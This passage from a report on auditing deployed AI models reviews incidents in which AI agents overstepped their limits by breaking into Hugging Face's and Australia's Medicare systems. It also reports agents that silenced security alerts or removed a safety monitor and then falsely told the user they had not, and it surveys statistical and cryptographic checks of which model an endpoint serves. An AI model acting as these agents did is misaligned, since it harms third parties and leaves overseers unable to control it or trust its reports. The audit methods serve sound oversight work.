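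A later, more detailed timeline by Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs the agent left on a code sandbox. The true number may be higher, because the timeline includes only the actions investigators could recover.

The two companies solved the case by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. While investigating, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software server.

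On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the break-in had ended six days before that alert and had already been public for three days. In the technical report, the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Identifying the models involved also took time. The first announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's later tests showed that a model's behavior also depended on its harness and standing instructions. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold under the ones OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

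### The Medicare breach

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour and found an earlier break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

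OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

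ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the government's time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

Neither OpenAI, which ran the agent, nor Services Australia, which ran the portal, noticed the breach in June, though either could have. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI's record of its own agents' runs finally revealed the breach. The government had no access to that record, so it depended on OpenAI to check it and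 report what it found.

The government also had to ask which data the agent had read. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and that the information it had accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete OpenAI's records were.

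Jose and Thomas report a better reason for calm from the defence minister, Richard Marles, who said the portal did not contain individual claims, bank details or medical histories. An agent therefore could not have read those records there, whatever its log contains. The hospital does not have that reassurance, because its agent works among patient records all day and the auditor would have to rely on access logs.

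### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases from earlier that month in which agents doing routine coding work weakened software that monitors for misbehaviour. On 3 October, an agent using the model GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts. In the other case, an agent using GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor from a program it was moving and told the user it had not. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

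OpenAI controlled everything involved, including the monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in the first case the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, not that it had silenced the alerts. No automatic control stopped either run. OpenAI rated both cases below its highest severity level, the only one that triggers an immediate call to its security team.

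Discovery was probably much quicker than in the summer. The Pulse of NH reports that someone discovered the missing monitor on 6 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the agent removed it that day. If both are right, the discovery took less than a day. Neither outlet reports which record revealed the removal. OpenAI made both cases public within 17 days of the first, but still had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

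An auditor checking which policies applied could have wrongly concluded that the monitor stayed in place, either from the settings at the start of the task, which included it, or from the agent's own account at the end, which denied any change. One false denial does not show that Astra usually behaves this way, but it is reason enough to look for evidence of active policies in records the agent cannot write.

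Help Net Security also reports several cases in which an OpenAI agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. The monitor still covered the agent, but not the work it had started. The hospital could have the same gap if its agent handed some drafts to a second agent whose output bypassed the content filter. OpenAI has since instructed the automatic reviewer for its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to shut down any kind of work if its staff cannot make a good case that the work is adequately monitored.

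### Did the operators' records work?

These cases can also be read more favourably, as showing that the operators' own records were adequate. OpenAI's records of its agents' runs were detailed enough for it to find in August a break-in that the Australian government had missed in June. Its monitoring tools raised alerts about the ExploitGym agents twice before those agents reached Hugging Face. In the first October case, the monitor kept recording after the alerts had stopped. Often the failure lay with the people and procedures that were supposed to act on the records, and better cryptography would not have helped a team that saw an alert and let the run continue. A hospital with equally good records could find out a great deal about what its system did in March, even if it started looking in April.

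This reading is largely right about what an operator can learn, but it is less useful to the relying party. In the Medicare case, one company held the decisive record, searched it when it chose to, and reported the result four weeks later. Without that report, the government might still not know what had happened.

The relying party can still give different weight to different parts of an operator's incident report. A company gains little by inventing a break-in to a government website, so OpenAI's admission of one is strong evidence that it happened. Reassuring statements, such as that the agent reached no patient records or that Claude's quality never depends on demand, are weaker evidence, because a company would like to publish them whether or not they were true.

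The Hugging Face case is the best supported of the four because two companies with different interests held matching records. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

### Failures that nobody has published

Case reports cannot show how common such failures are. A failure appears in them only if someone discovers it and then someone discloses it:

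P(published) = P(discovered) × P(disclosed, if discovered)

Ten published cases could represent 20 failures if companies publish half of them, or 1,000 if they publish one in a hundred. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer, and the companies do not know how many failures they have missed. When OpenAI released six more cases in September 2026, it warned readers not to infer from them how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

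At least one known case went undisclosed for a time. In September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers. Some of the pages had been deleted, and four researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. The edit history that brought the case to light did not belong to OpenAI or its agents.

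OpenAI has since adopted a framework that lets any employee flag a case and ask for its publication, though technical staff decide whether to publish it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

The published delays are not typical. They probably underrepresent both the longest delays and the shortest. Failures that nobody has discovered yet are missing, and companies seldom write a public report about a fault that an engineer noticed and fixed within the hour.

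Three of the four cases involve OpenAI, but this does not show that its systems fail most often. OpenAI conducted a very large search of its own records and published some of what it found, while a company that never searched would have nothing to publish. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

In the three OpenAI cases, the auditor's third question, about policies, would have been the hardest to answer correctly at the time. The answers in the table come mostly from the operators and date from after the discovery.

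| Case | Where did it run? | Which model ran? | Which policies applied? | Which data did the agent read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's worse answers, August to September 2025 | On the company's service, with some requests sent to the wrong servers | Claude models, with faults in the serving software that users' complaints exposed | Not in question | Not in question |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | In OpenAI's sandbox at first, then also on Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI suspected only on 20 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model; Hugging Face could not tell from its own records | Isolation from the internet, which failed in May and again in July | Credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories |
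| Medicare portal, June 2026 | In an internal OpenAI evaluation, from which the agent entered a government portal; the government learned of it in September | An internal OpenAI agent | The portal's access restrictions, which failed; the agent lacked the usual safeguards | Aggregate statistics and internal file names, by OpenAI's account |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Inside OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol in one case, GPT-6 Astra in the other | Monitoring without alerts in one case; no monitor in the other, which the agent denied | Not in question |

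## Tests that identify a model from its answers

Most of the evidence discussed so far comes from the operator. An auditor can gather other evidence without access to the servers by sending prompts to the hospital's endpoint (the address where users send their requests) and studying the answers. Because the hospital's model is open-weight, the auditor can also download the approved release and run it on a separate machine as a reference copy.

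Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several simple comparisons in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that they work badly. Models asked to identify themselves gave their family and developer but no reliable information about their size or compression, and a hidden instruction could usually make them claim another name. Exam scores did not reveal quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. On one general knowledge exam, a quantised copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% and the original 78.2%. Exact matching was too strict. Even with randomness switched off, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of the same models run locally, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software.

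### Comparing two samples of answers

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce many answers, some more often than others. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a statistical test based on this variation. The auditor samples answers from both the endpoint and the reference weights, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution.

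They measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. Their preferred similarity score, *k*, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If *y* and *y′* are independent answers from the reference P, and *z* and *z′* are independent answers from the endpoint Q, then

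MMD²(P, Q) = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E means the average over many draws. Another way to calculate it is to turn each answer into a list of numbers recording which token is in each position, then average the lists from each source. MMD is the distance between the two average lists.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word description of a patient. The approved model answers "stable" 60% of the time and "improving" 40%, while a retrained copy answers "stable" 30% of the time and "improving" 70%. Two answers from the approved model match with probability 0.52, two from the copy with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.46. The squared MMD is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two models gave each answer with the same probability.

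Real samples differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. One method works as follows:

1. Calculate the squared MMD between the two samples.
2. Shuffle the answers to each prompt between the samples and calculate it again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Flag the endpoint if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

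If both samples come from the same model, shuffling answers between them does not change their statistical distribution, and the test wrongly flags the endpoint about 5% of the time. The test's power is its probability of flagging an endpoint that serves a different model.

Gao and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 25 prompts, each a request to continue a short piece of Wikipedia text, and limited answers to 50 tokens. They compared the original models with quantised copies and with copies that hid a statistical watermark in their text. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 in all, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting the mild compression from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

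They also retrained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples. After one pass through those examples, the test had more than a 50% chance of detecting the change, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for the auditor, because the copy that someone retrained in February might also answer unrelated prompts differently. The auditor would then not need to guess which letters it was trained on.

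Suppose the test has 77.4% power against that copy. The approved model would pass 95% of the time and the copy 22.6%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.226, or about 4.2. A pass would raise the auditor's odds that the approved model is running from 9:1 to about 38:1. That is stronger evidence than the hospital's own report (a ratio of 2) but weaker than the trusted digest (100).

### Compressed copies and hidden instructions

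Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell original models from quantised copies, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Their MMD tests of quantised copies of smaller models had less than 20% power, lower than the earlier study would suggest. The shuffling method they used can reduce power, but it may not explain the whole difference. An auditor should therefore measure a test's power on the approved model and a known altered copy before relying on a pass.

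Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The auditor draws 100 answers to that prompt from the reference copy, then scores these and the endpoint's answer by how high their tokens rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. The auditor then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If the models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts the positions should be spread evenly. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test.

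The researchers gave the rank-based test and the MMD test 100 endpoint answers each, and averaged their power over all shares of substituted answers, from 0% to 100%. The rank-based test averaged 39% to 64% against 4-bit copies of three models, and MMD averaged 21% to 63%. Neither reliably detected the 8-bit copies, which are closer to the originals.

Both tests did much better when the researchers added a hidden instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank-based test then averaged 86% to 90%. An endpoint with the right weights can therefore fail the tests because of instructions added to its input. This would help an auditor looking for tampering, but the hospital's harness also adds instructions to every request, so the auditor would need to run the reference copy in the same harness or ask for access to the model without it.

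### Allowing for honest differences in settings

Even a trivial difference can cause a false alarm. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of live services, one provider left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character, and the MMD test flagged the provider every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the provider only 21% of the time.

Providers also choose different temperatures, which make a model's answers more or less random, and some discourage it from repeating words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such choices. They assumed that a change of settings makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising to the reference model, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that remain very surprising. The test has four steps:

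1. The reference model reads each answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token.
2. Each answer gets a score *z*, which is its total surprisal minus the total the reference model expected, divided by the standard deviation of that total.
3. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero.
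4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are more than an honest one would plausibly produce.

To set the limit, the researchers ran the reference model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the number of unusual answers that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and used the highest of these numbers as the limit. In one set of tests with short answers, the limit was seven out of 200.

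The highest false-alarm rate on 26 endpoints classified as honest was 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from another model, a test using 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 comparisons. A test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. With the same allowance for honest settings, the MMD and rank-based tests had no power to detect 10% substitution.

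The settings that the test accepts as legitimate include compressed weights, and endpoints serving 4-bit models passed when their answers were short. If the hospital's committee approved only the uncompressed release, a pass would not show that the hospital had complied. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one set of longer answers, the test almost never detected that release, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers.

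### When only some answers come from another model

Suppose the hospital's contractor sends only a share *s* of the wards' requests to a cheaper model. If P is the approved model's distribution and R the cheaper model's, the endpoint's distribution is

Q = (1 − *s*)P + *s*R.

The average list of numbers for Q moves only a fraction *s* of the way from P's average to R's. It follows that

MMD(P, Q) = *s* × MMD(P, R), and MMD²(P, Q) = *s*² × MMD²(P, R).

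In the one-word example, replacing 10% of the answers would change the chance of "stable" from 60% to 57%. The squared MMD would be 0.0018, compared with 0.18 for a full replacement. When two samples of *N* answers come from the same model, chance produces a squared MMD roughly proportional to 1/*N*, so detecting a difference one hundredth as large equally reliably takes about 100 times as many answers. If 250 answers were enough to detect a full replacement, the auditor would need about 25,000 to detect 10% substitution. At 100 discharge summaries a day, the wards would take 250 days to request that many.

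Published results broadly agree with the square rule. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Under the rule, detecting that share would take 25 times as many answers as detecting a full replacement. The rank-based test follows the same rule. Zhu and colleagues proved that the sample size it needs is inversely proportional to a squared distance, which also shrinks with *s*².

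The results of Mei and colleagues allow a more direct check. If the rule holds, halving the share from 10% to 5% should require four times as many requests for the same chance of detection. The table gives this chance for three substitutes for the model Qwen3.8-27B, with short answers:

| Substitute | 10% share, 100 requests | 5% share, 200 requests | 5% share, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 97% | 76% | 96% |
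| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 53% | 29% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 19% | 9% | 17% |

Doubling the number of requests did not restore the test's power, but quadrupling it roughly did. The square rule fits larger shares less well. For the two Qwen substitutes, going from a 25% share to a 10% share required only two to four times as many requests, while the rule predicts about six times as many.

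Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, explain why the cost sometimes rises more slowly. A cheaper model may give some answers that the approved model would almost never give, and one of these can be enough to expose it. If a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers are this unusual, and the auditor accepts a probability *δ* of missing them all, the number of requests needed is about

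*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*s* × *q*).

With *s* = 10%, *q* = 50% and *δ* = 5%, the auditor needs 60 requests. Halving *s* only doubles the number. The researchers looked for such answers by asking models for random numbers, which each model chooses unevenly in its own way. For pairs of commercial models that the method could tell apart, it typically needed about 8 requests to detect a 40% share, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. Under the square rule, a method that needed 8 requests at 40% would have needed 512 at 5%.

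Those figures measure how well the method ranks honest and altered endpoints. The version meant for practical use fixes its false-alarm rate in advance, and the number of answers it needs follows the square rule. Closely related models are also harder to tell apart, because few of their answers are unusual enough to be conclusive. A retrained copy of the hospital's model is very closely related to the original, so the auditor should plan for the square rule unless a trial with a similar copy gives a better result.

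### Audits of commercial endpoints

In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies serving four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the developer's weights. They accepted answers consistent with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, and each test cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from the reference as much as a different model would.

Some resellers appear to sell one model under another's name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services by fingerprinting, which compares answers to chosen questions with profiles of known models. For 11 of the 24, the closest profile belonged to a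 different model from the one advertised. Two services' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On questions from a medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

The researchers also tested both methods on endpoints they had built themselves, where they knew the true model. Fingerprinting wrongly rejected 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly rejected about 5% and missed 19%. Wrongful rejections at these rates are too rare to explain 11 failures out of 24, though live services may be harder to judge than the endpoints the researchers built.

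In the newest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, which are companies that pass requests on to other firms' models. Each relay offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often got wrong. They sent each question five times to the relay and five times to the developer's service.

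Seven of the ten low-priced relays had significantly different accuracy for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Chance is a less likely explanation for the worst result, in which a low-priced relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly and the official service answered all of them correctly. The gap was almost as large when the researchers tested again.

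The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later for 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven gained or lost a flag. They did not compare the official services with themselves in the same way, so some of these changes may have been noise. They also mixed answers from known models to see what their test would miss. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, replaced it in 10% of answers, the test never detected the substitution, and at 25% it did so only 4% of the time. Relays that passed could therefore still be substituting some answers.

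A difference in answers does not show what caused it. Wu and colleagues point out that changed instructions, different settings or stored answers could explain a lower score. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, and their method told the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantisation and low-level differences in the software. An auditor who counted every such difference as fraud would accuse providers that were serving the right model, so a difference is better treated as a reason to ask the hospital for its configuration and test again.

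### References, evasion and requests outside the sample

The MMD test, the rank-based test and API-TAIL all need a trustworthy reference. The hospital's auditor can get one from the developer, but outsiders cannot download the weights of a closed model such as Claude Opus 5. They can compare a reseller with the developer's own service, as the two audits of resellers did. For the developer's service itself, they can only compare today's answers with a sample they saved earlier, as Gao and colleagues also suggest. This can show that the service changed, but it cannot detect a wrong model that was already in place when they saved the sample.

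Faults that affect few requests are also hard to find this way. The routing fault in Anthropic's 2025 case at first affected 0.8% of one model's requests. By the square rule, detecting a fault that changes that share of answers takes about 15,600 times as many answers as detecting one that changes them all.

A dishonest operator may also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known exam questions, then sends matches to the approved model and all other prompts to the cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using ordinary prompts from real conversations and never repeating one, though they have not tested their method against an operator who knows how it works. The hospital's auditor could also send test prompts from the wards' own accounts, mixed with the day's work, because an administrator could connect a visitor's account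 to the approved model. A more determined operator could train a cheaper model to imitate the approved one's fingerprint. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that other researchers have demonstrated this.

A bigger problem for this audit is that the auditor needs to know which model the hospital used in March but can only query the one running in April. A hospital that used an altered copy in March and restored the approved model on 1 April would pass every test without cheating. *API-TAIL* could partly solve this because it scores finished text. The auditor could apply it to the prompts and drafts that the hospital saved in March, provided that doctors had not edited them. But the hospital supplies those files, and it could have generated new drafts later with the approved model. The auditor would need separate evidence that the saved drafts were the ones the wards received.

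Even in April, a sample covers only part of the work. Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity requires that, for every input in the agreed workload, the distribution of the service's answers differ from the contracted model's by no more than a small, fixed amount. A test on 200 prompts can support a claim about similar prompts, but it could miss an operator who used another model only at night or only for very long records. Random sampling across wards and hours would make such a substitution harder to hide. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, the MMD and rank-based tests check whether answers fit a distribution. They do not tie a particular answer to a particular computation, and doing so generally requires the operator's cooperation.

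These tests also provide little evidence on the auditor's last two questions. If a content filter blocks one draft in a thousand, a sample of 200 answers would probably look the same with the filter on or off. Wu and colleagues had to check permissions separately, and found four relays that returned requests to use tools after the researchers had switched tools off. The answers provide even less evidence about what data the agent accessed. The approved model could draft a typical discharge summary after the agent had opened the records of a patient on another ward.

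## Recomputation and mathematical proof of a model's output

Comparing samples of answers can show that an endpoint usually behaves like the approved model, but not that the model produced a particular discharge summary. An auditor can check a single output in two ways. In recomputation, the operator saves part of the calculation as the model runs, and an auditor who has the weights repeats the calculation and compares the results. In cryptographic proof, the operator supplies a file that the auditor can verify without rerunning the model and, in some designs, without seeing its weights.

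Both methods work best with a commitment, a short string, such as a hash, that fixes some data before anyone chooses which part to inspect. If the hospital gives the auditor a commitment to each calculation on the day it happens, the hospital can't later prepare a clean calculation for the few summaries the auditor picks.

Checking an output also tests the software that served the model, which a digest of the weights does not. The compiler error that affected Claude in 2025 left the weights unchanged, but it sometimes removed the most likely word from the candidates. Rerunning the model on correct software would sometimes have produced a different word.

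### Why the same model gives slightly different numbers

AI chips usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order in which a chip adds numbers can therefore change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

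A language model computes each of its internal values by adding up thousands of products. Different chips split these sums differently, and the serving software may also change the split depending on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a chip processes together. Because of rounding, two runs of the same weights can then differ in the last digits even if nobody has tampered with either. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that one changed choice changes every token after it.

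To prevent this, the checker usually feeds the model the prompt and the operator's finished answer, so that both runs follow the same words. The checker then compares the numbers at each position, which should differ only slightly.

A checker can also demand exact agreement if they know the type of chip, the software versions, how the operator divided the model between chips, and the size of each batch. Alternatively, the operator can use software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this can be slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites Verde, a system that resolves disputes between machines by rerunning the computation. Verde's library of reproducible operations slowed 32-bit inference on a single chip by 58% to 98%.

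Most schemes instead accept small differences, but an honest operator can fail the check if the tolerance is badly chosen. Song found an example in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. Under its default settings, some calculations rounded partial sums to 16 bits, while the tolerance assumed 32. Song checked 3,024 rows of values from these calculations in one small model, and 2,268 exceeded the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31, although nobody had changed the weights.

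### TOPLOC's fingerprints of the last layer

Activations are the intermediate values that one layer of a model passes to the next. TOPLOC, a recomputation method from 2025, uses them as a fingerprint:

1. As the model writes, the operator picks out the largest activations in the last layer.
2. The operator encodes them in a polynomial and stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.
3. The checker runs the same weights over the prompt and the finished answer. This is quicker than writing the answer, because the model can process existing text all at once.
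4. The checker compares the new activations with the stored ones and accepts the answer if the differences stay below fixed thresholds.

For an 800-token discharge summary, the fingerprint would take up about 6.5 kilobytes. The hospital wrote 3,100 summaries in March, and their fingerprints would take up about 20 megabytes. The auditor can download the weights but would also need to read the prompts, which contain patient records.

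*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC on a model with 13 billion weights. Making the fingerprint added 0.14 seconds to an inference of about 10 seconds, and the checker needed 71 gigabytes of memory on an AI chip. TOPLOC caught nearly all the attacks its own designers had proposed, such as a hidden instruction to praise tacos. Its overall detection rate was 83%, because the tests also included attacks that changed earlier layers or the prompt but barely affected the last layer's largest activations. It also caught only 62% of runs with 4-bit weights.

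Baser and colleagues were promoting a rival method and designed some of these attacks to exploit TOPLOC's weakness, but a dishonest operator could do the same. Other forms of recomputation may be more sensitive. DiFR, also from 2025, can compare compressed activations, or have both sides use the same random numbers so that an honest rerun nearly always picks the same tokens. Song reports that DiFR's scores separated 4-bit copies from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen 4-bit sample scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one over 99.9% of the time.

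### IMMACULATE's random audits

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check for services that keep their weights secret. The check uses logits, the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens and that software turns into probabilities.

1. The operator publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. For each answer, the operator saves the logits, or a shorter record of the top-ranked tokens, and sends the user a hash of what it saved. The record takes about a kilobyte per token.
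3. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary user and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers.
4. For each audited answer, the operator reruns the full-precision model along the same tokens and proves how far the saved logits are from the new ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

One distance the researchers used is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one run gives "stable" 60% and "improving" 40%, and another gives them 45% and 55%, the distance is 0.15. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7% in 8-bit runs, and 11% when a much smaller Llama model had produced the output.

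To set the cut-offs, the researchers ran the honest model and an 8-bit copy on the same sample questions. They chose the cut-offs that gave the fewest false alarms while catching more than 5% of the 8-bit copy's answers. On new questions, the check flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit answers, depending on the model and the type of question, and between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model. It flagged none of the honest model's answers. The sample was too small to measure a very low false-alarm rate, so they extrapolated from the most extreme honest results and estimated a rate of less than one in 100,000. With some other cut-offs, the estimate rose to six in 100,000.

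Saving the logits slowed the service by 1% or less, but the proof step took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. In the prototype, Guo and colleagues ran this step in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an ordinary processor instead of producing a mathematical proof. The operator therefore doesn't need special AI chips, but the auditor still has to trust the processor's maker.

The method assumes that a dishonest operator wants to save money, cannot recognise the auditor, and will not spend extra computation on cheating. Guo and colleagues argue that such an operator gains nothing by inventing better logits, because calculating them would amount to running a better model. This argument may not apply to a hospital that kept using a rejected model because its doctors preferred it. The hospital's auditor also cannot send requests retroactively, but could choose among the hashes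 that the wards received in March if the hospital has kept the matching logits.

### How many outputs to check

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and a perfect test checks *k* of them at random, each check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of catching at least one wrong output is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A real test catches only a fraction *d* of the wrong outputs it examines, which changes the formula to

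1 − (1 − *pd*)^*k*.

The table shows roughly how many checks are needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one. For the two imperfect tests, it uses the lowest detection rates Guo and colleagues measured, 42% for a smaller model and 1.3% for 8-bit weights.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Perfect test | Test that catches 42% | Test that catches 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 70 | 2,300 |
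| 1% | 300 | 710 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7,100 | 230,000 |

The hospital's auditor had only 3,100 summaries from March, too few for the three largest numbers of checks. But these checks scale better than most tests that compare samples of answers. When the share of wrong outputs falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the auditor needs ten times as many checks, while most of those tests would need 100 times as many answers.

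This advantage lasts only while false alarms are rare. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, an honest operator would have about a 21% chance of at least one flag in 23,000 checks, so a single flag would not justify an accusation. Guo and colleagues suggest allowing up to three flags a day in 3,000 audits. An honest operator would exceed that limit on fewer than one day in 10 million. An operator that used 8-bit weights for a tenth of its answers would exceed it on at least 30% of days, and would have less than one chance in 40,000 of staying within it for 30 days.

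Random checks are a poor way to find one bad output. If one of the 3,100 summaries is wrong, checking 300 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it, even if the test is perfect. A doctor who is worried about a particular patient should ask for that patient's summary to be checked.

### Proving the whole calculation

In a cryptographic proof, the operator acts as the prover and turns the calculation into equations, such as "this value is the sum of these products". There can be an enormous number of them. Solberg estimates that a text of 16,384 tokens passing through a model with 32 billion weights produces about 600 billion values that the prover must commit to. The verifier does not check them one by one. In simplified form, the proof works like this:

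1. The prover commits to the weights and to every intermediate value.
2. The prover encodes the values as polynomials, arranged so that two polynomials are identical if all the equations hold.
3. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover reveals the value of each polynomial there, with evidence that it agrees with the commitments.
4. The verifier rejects the proof if the two values differ.

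Two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at no more than *D* points. Solberg's system picks from about 2^124 possible points, so different polynomials will almost certainly give different values. A zero-knowledge proof also mixes in random numbers so no one can learn anything about the weights from the revealed values.

zkLLM, the earlier benchmark from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion weights and took under 15 minutes per proof. Proofs have since come to need much less computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that works on a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Solberg's system, Sable, came out the same month. TensorCommitments and FlashProve-Next reduce the work by checking only a sample of the calculation.

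| System | Size of the model tested | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one inference | 4 seconds | The whole calculation, in integers |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches | 17 seconds | The whole calculation, in integers, but only one token of the answer by default |
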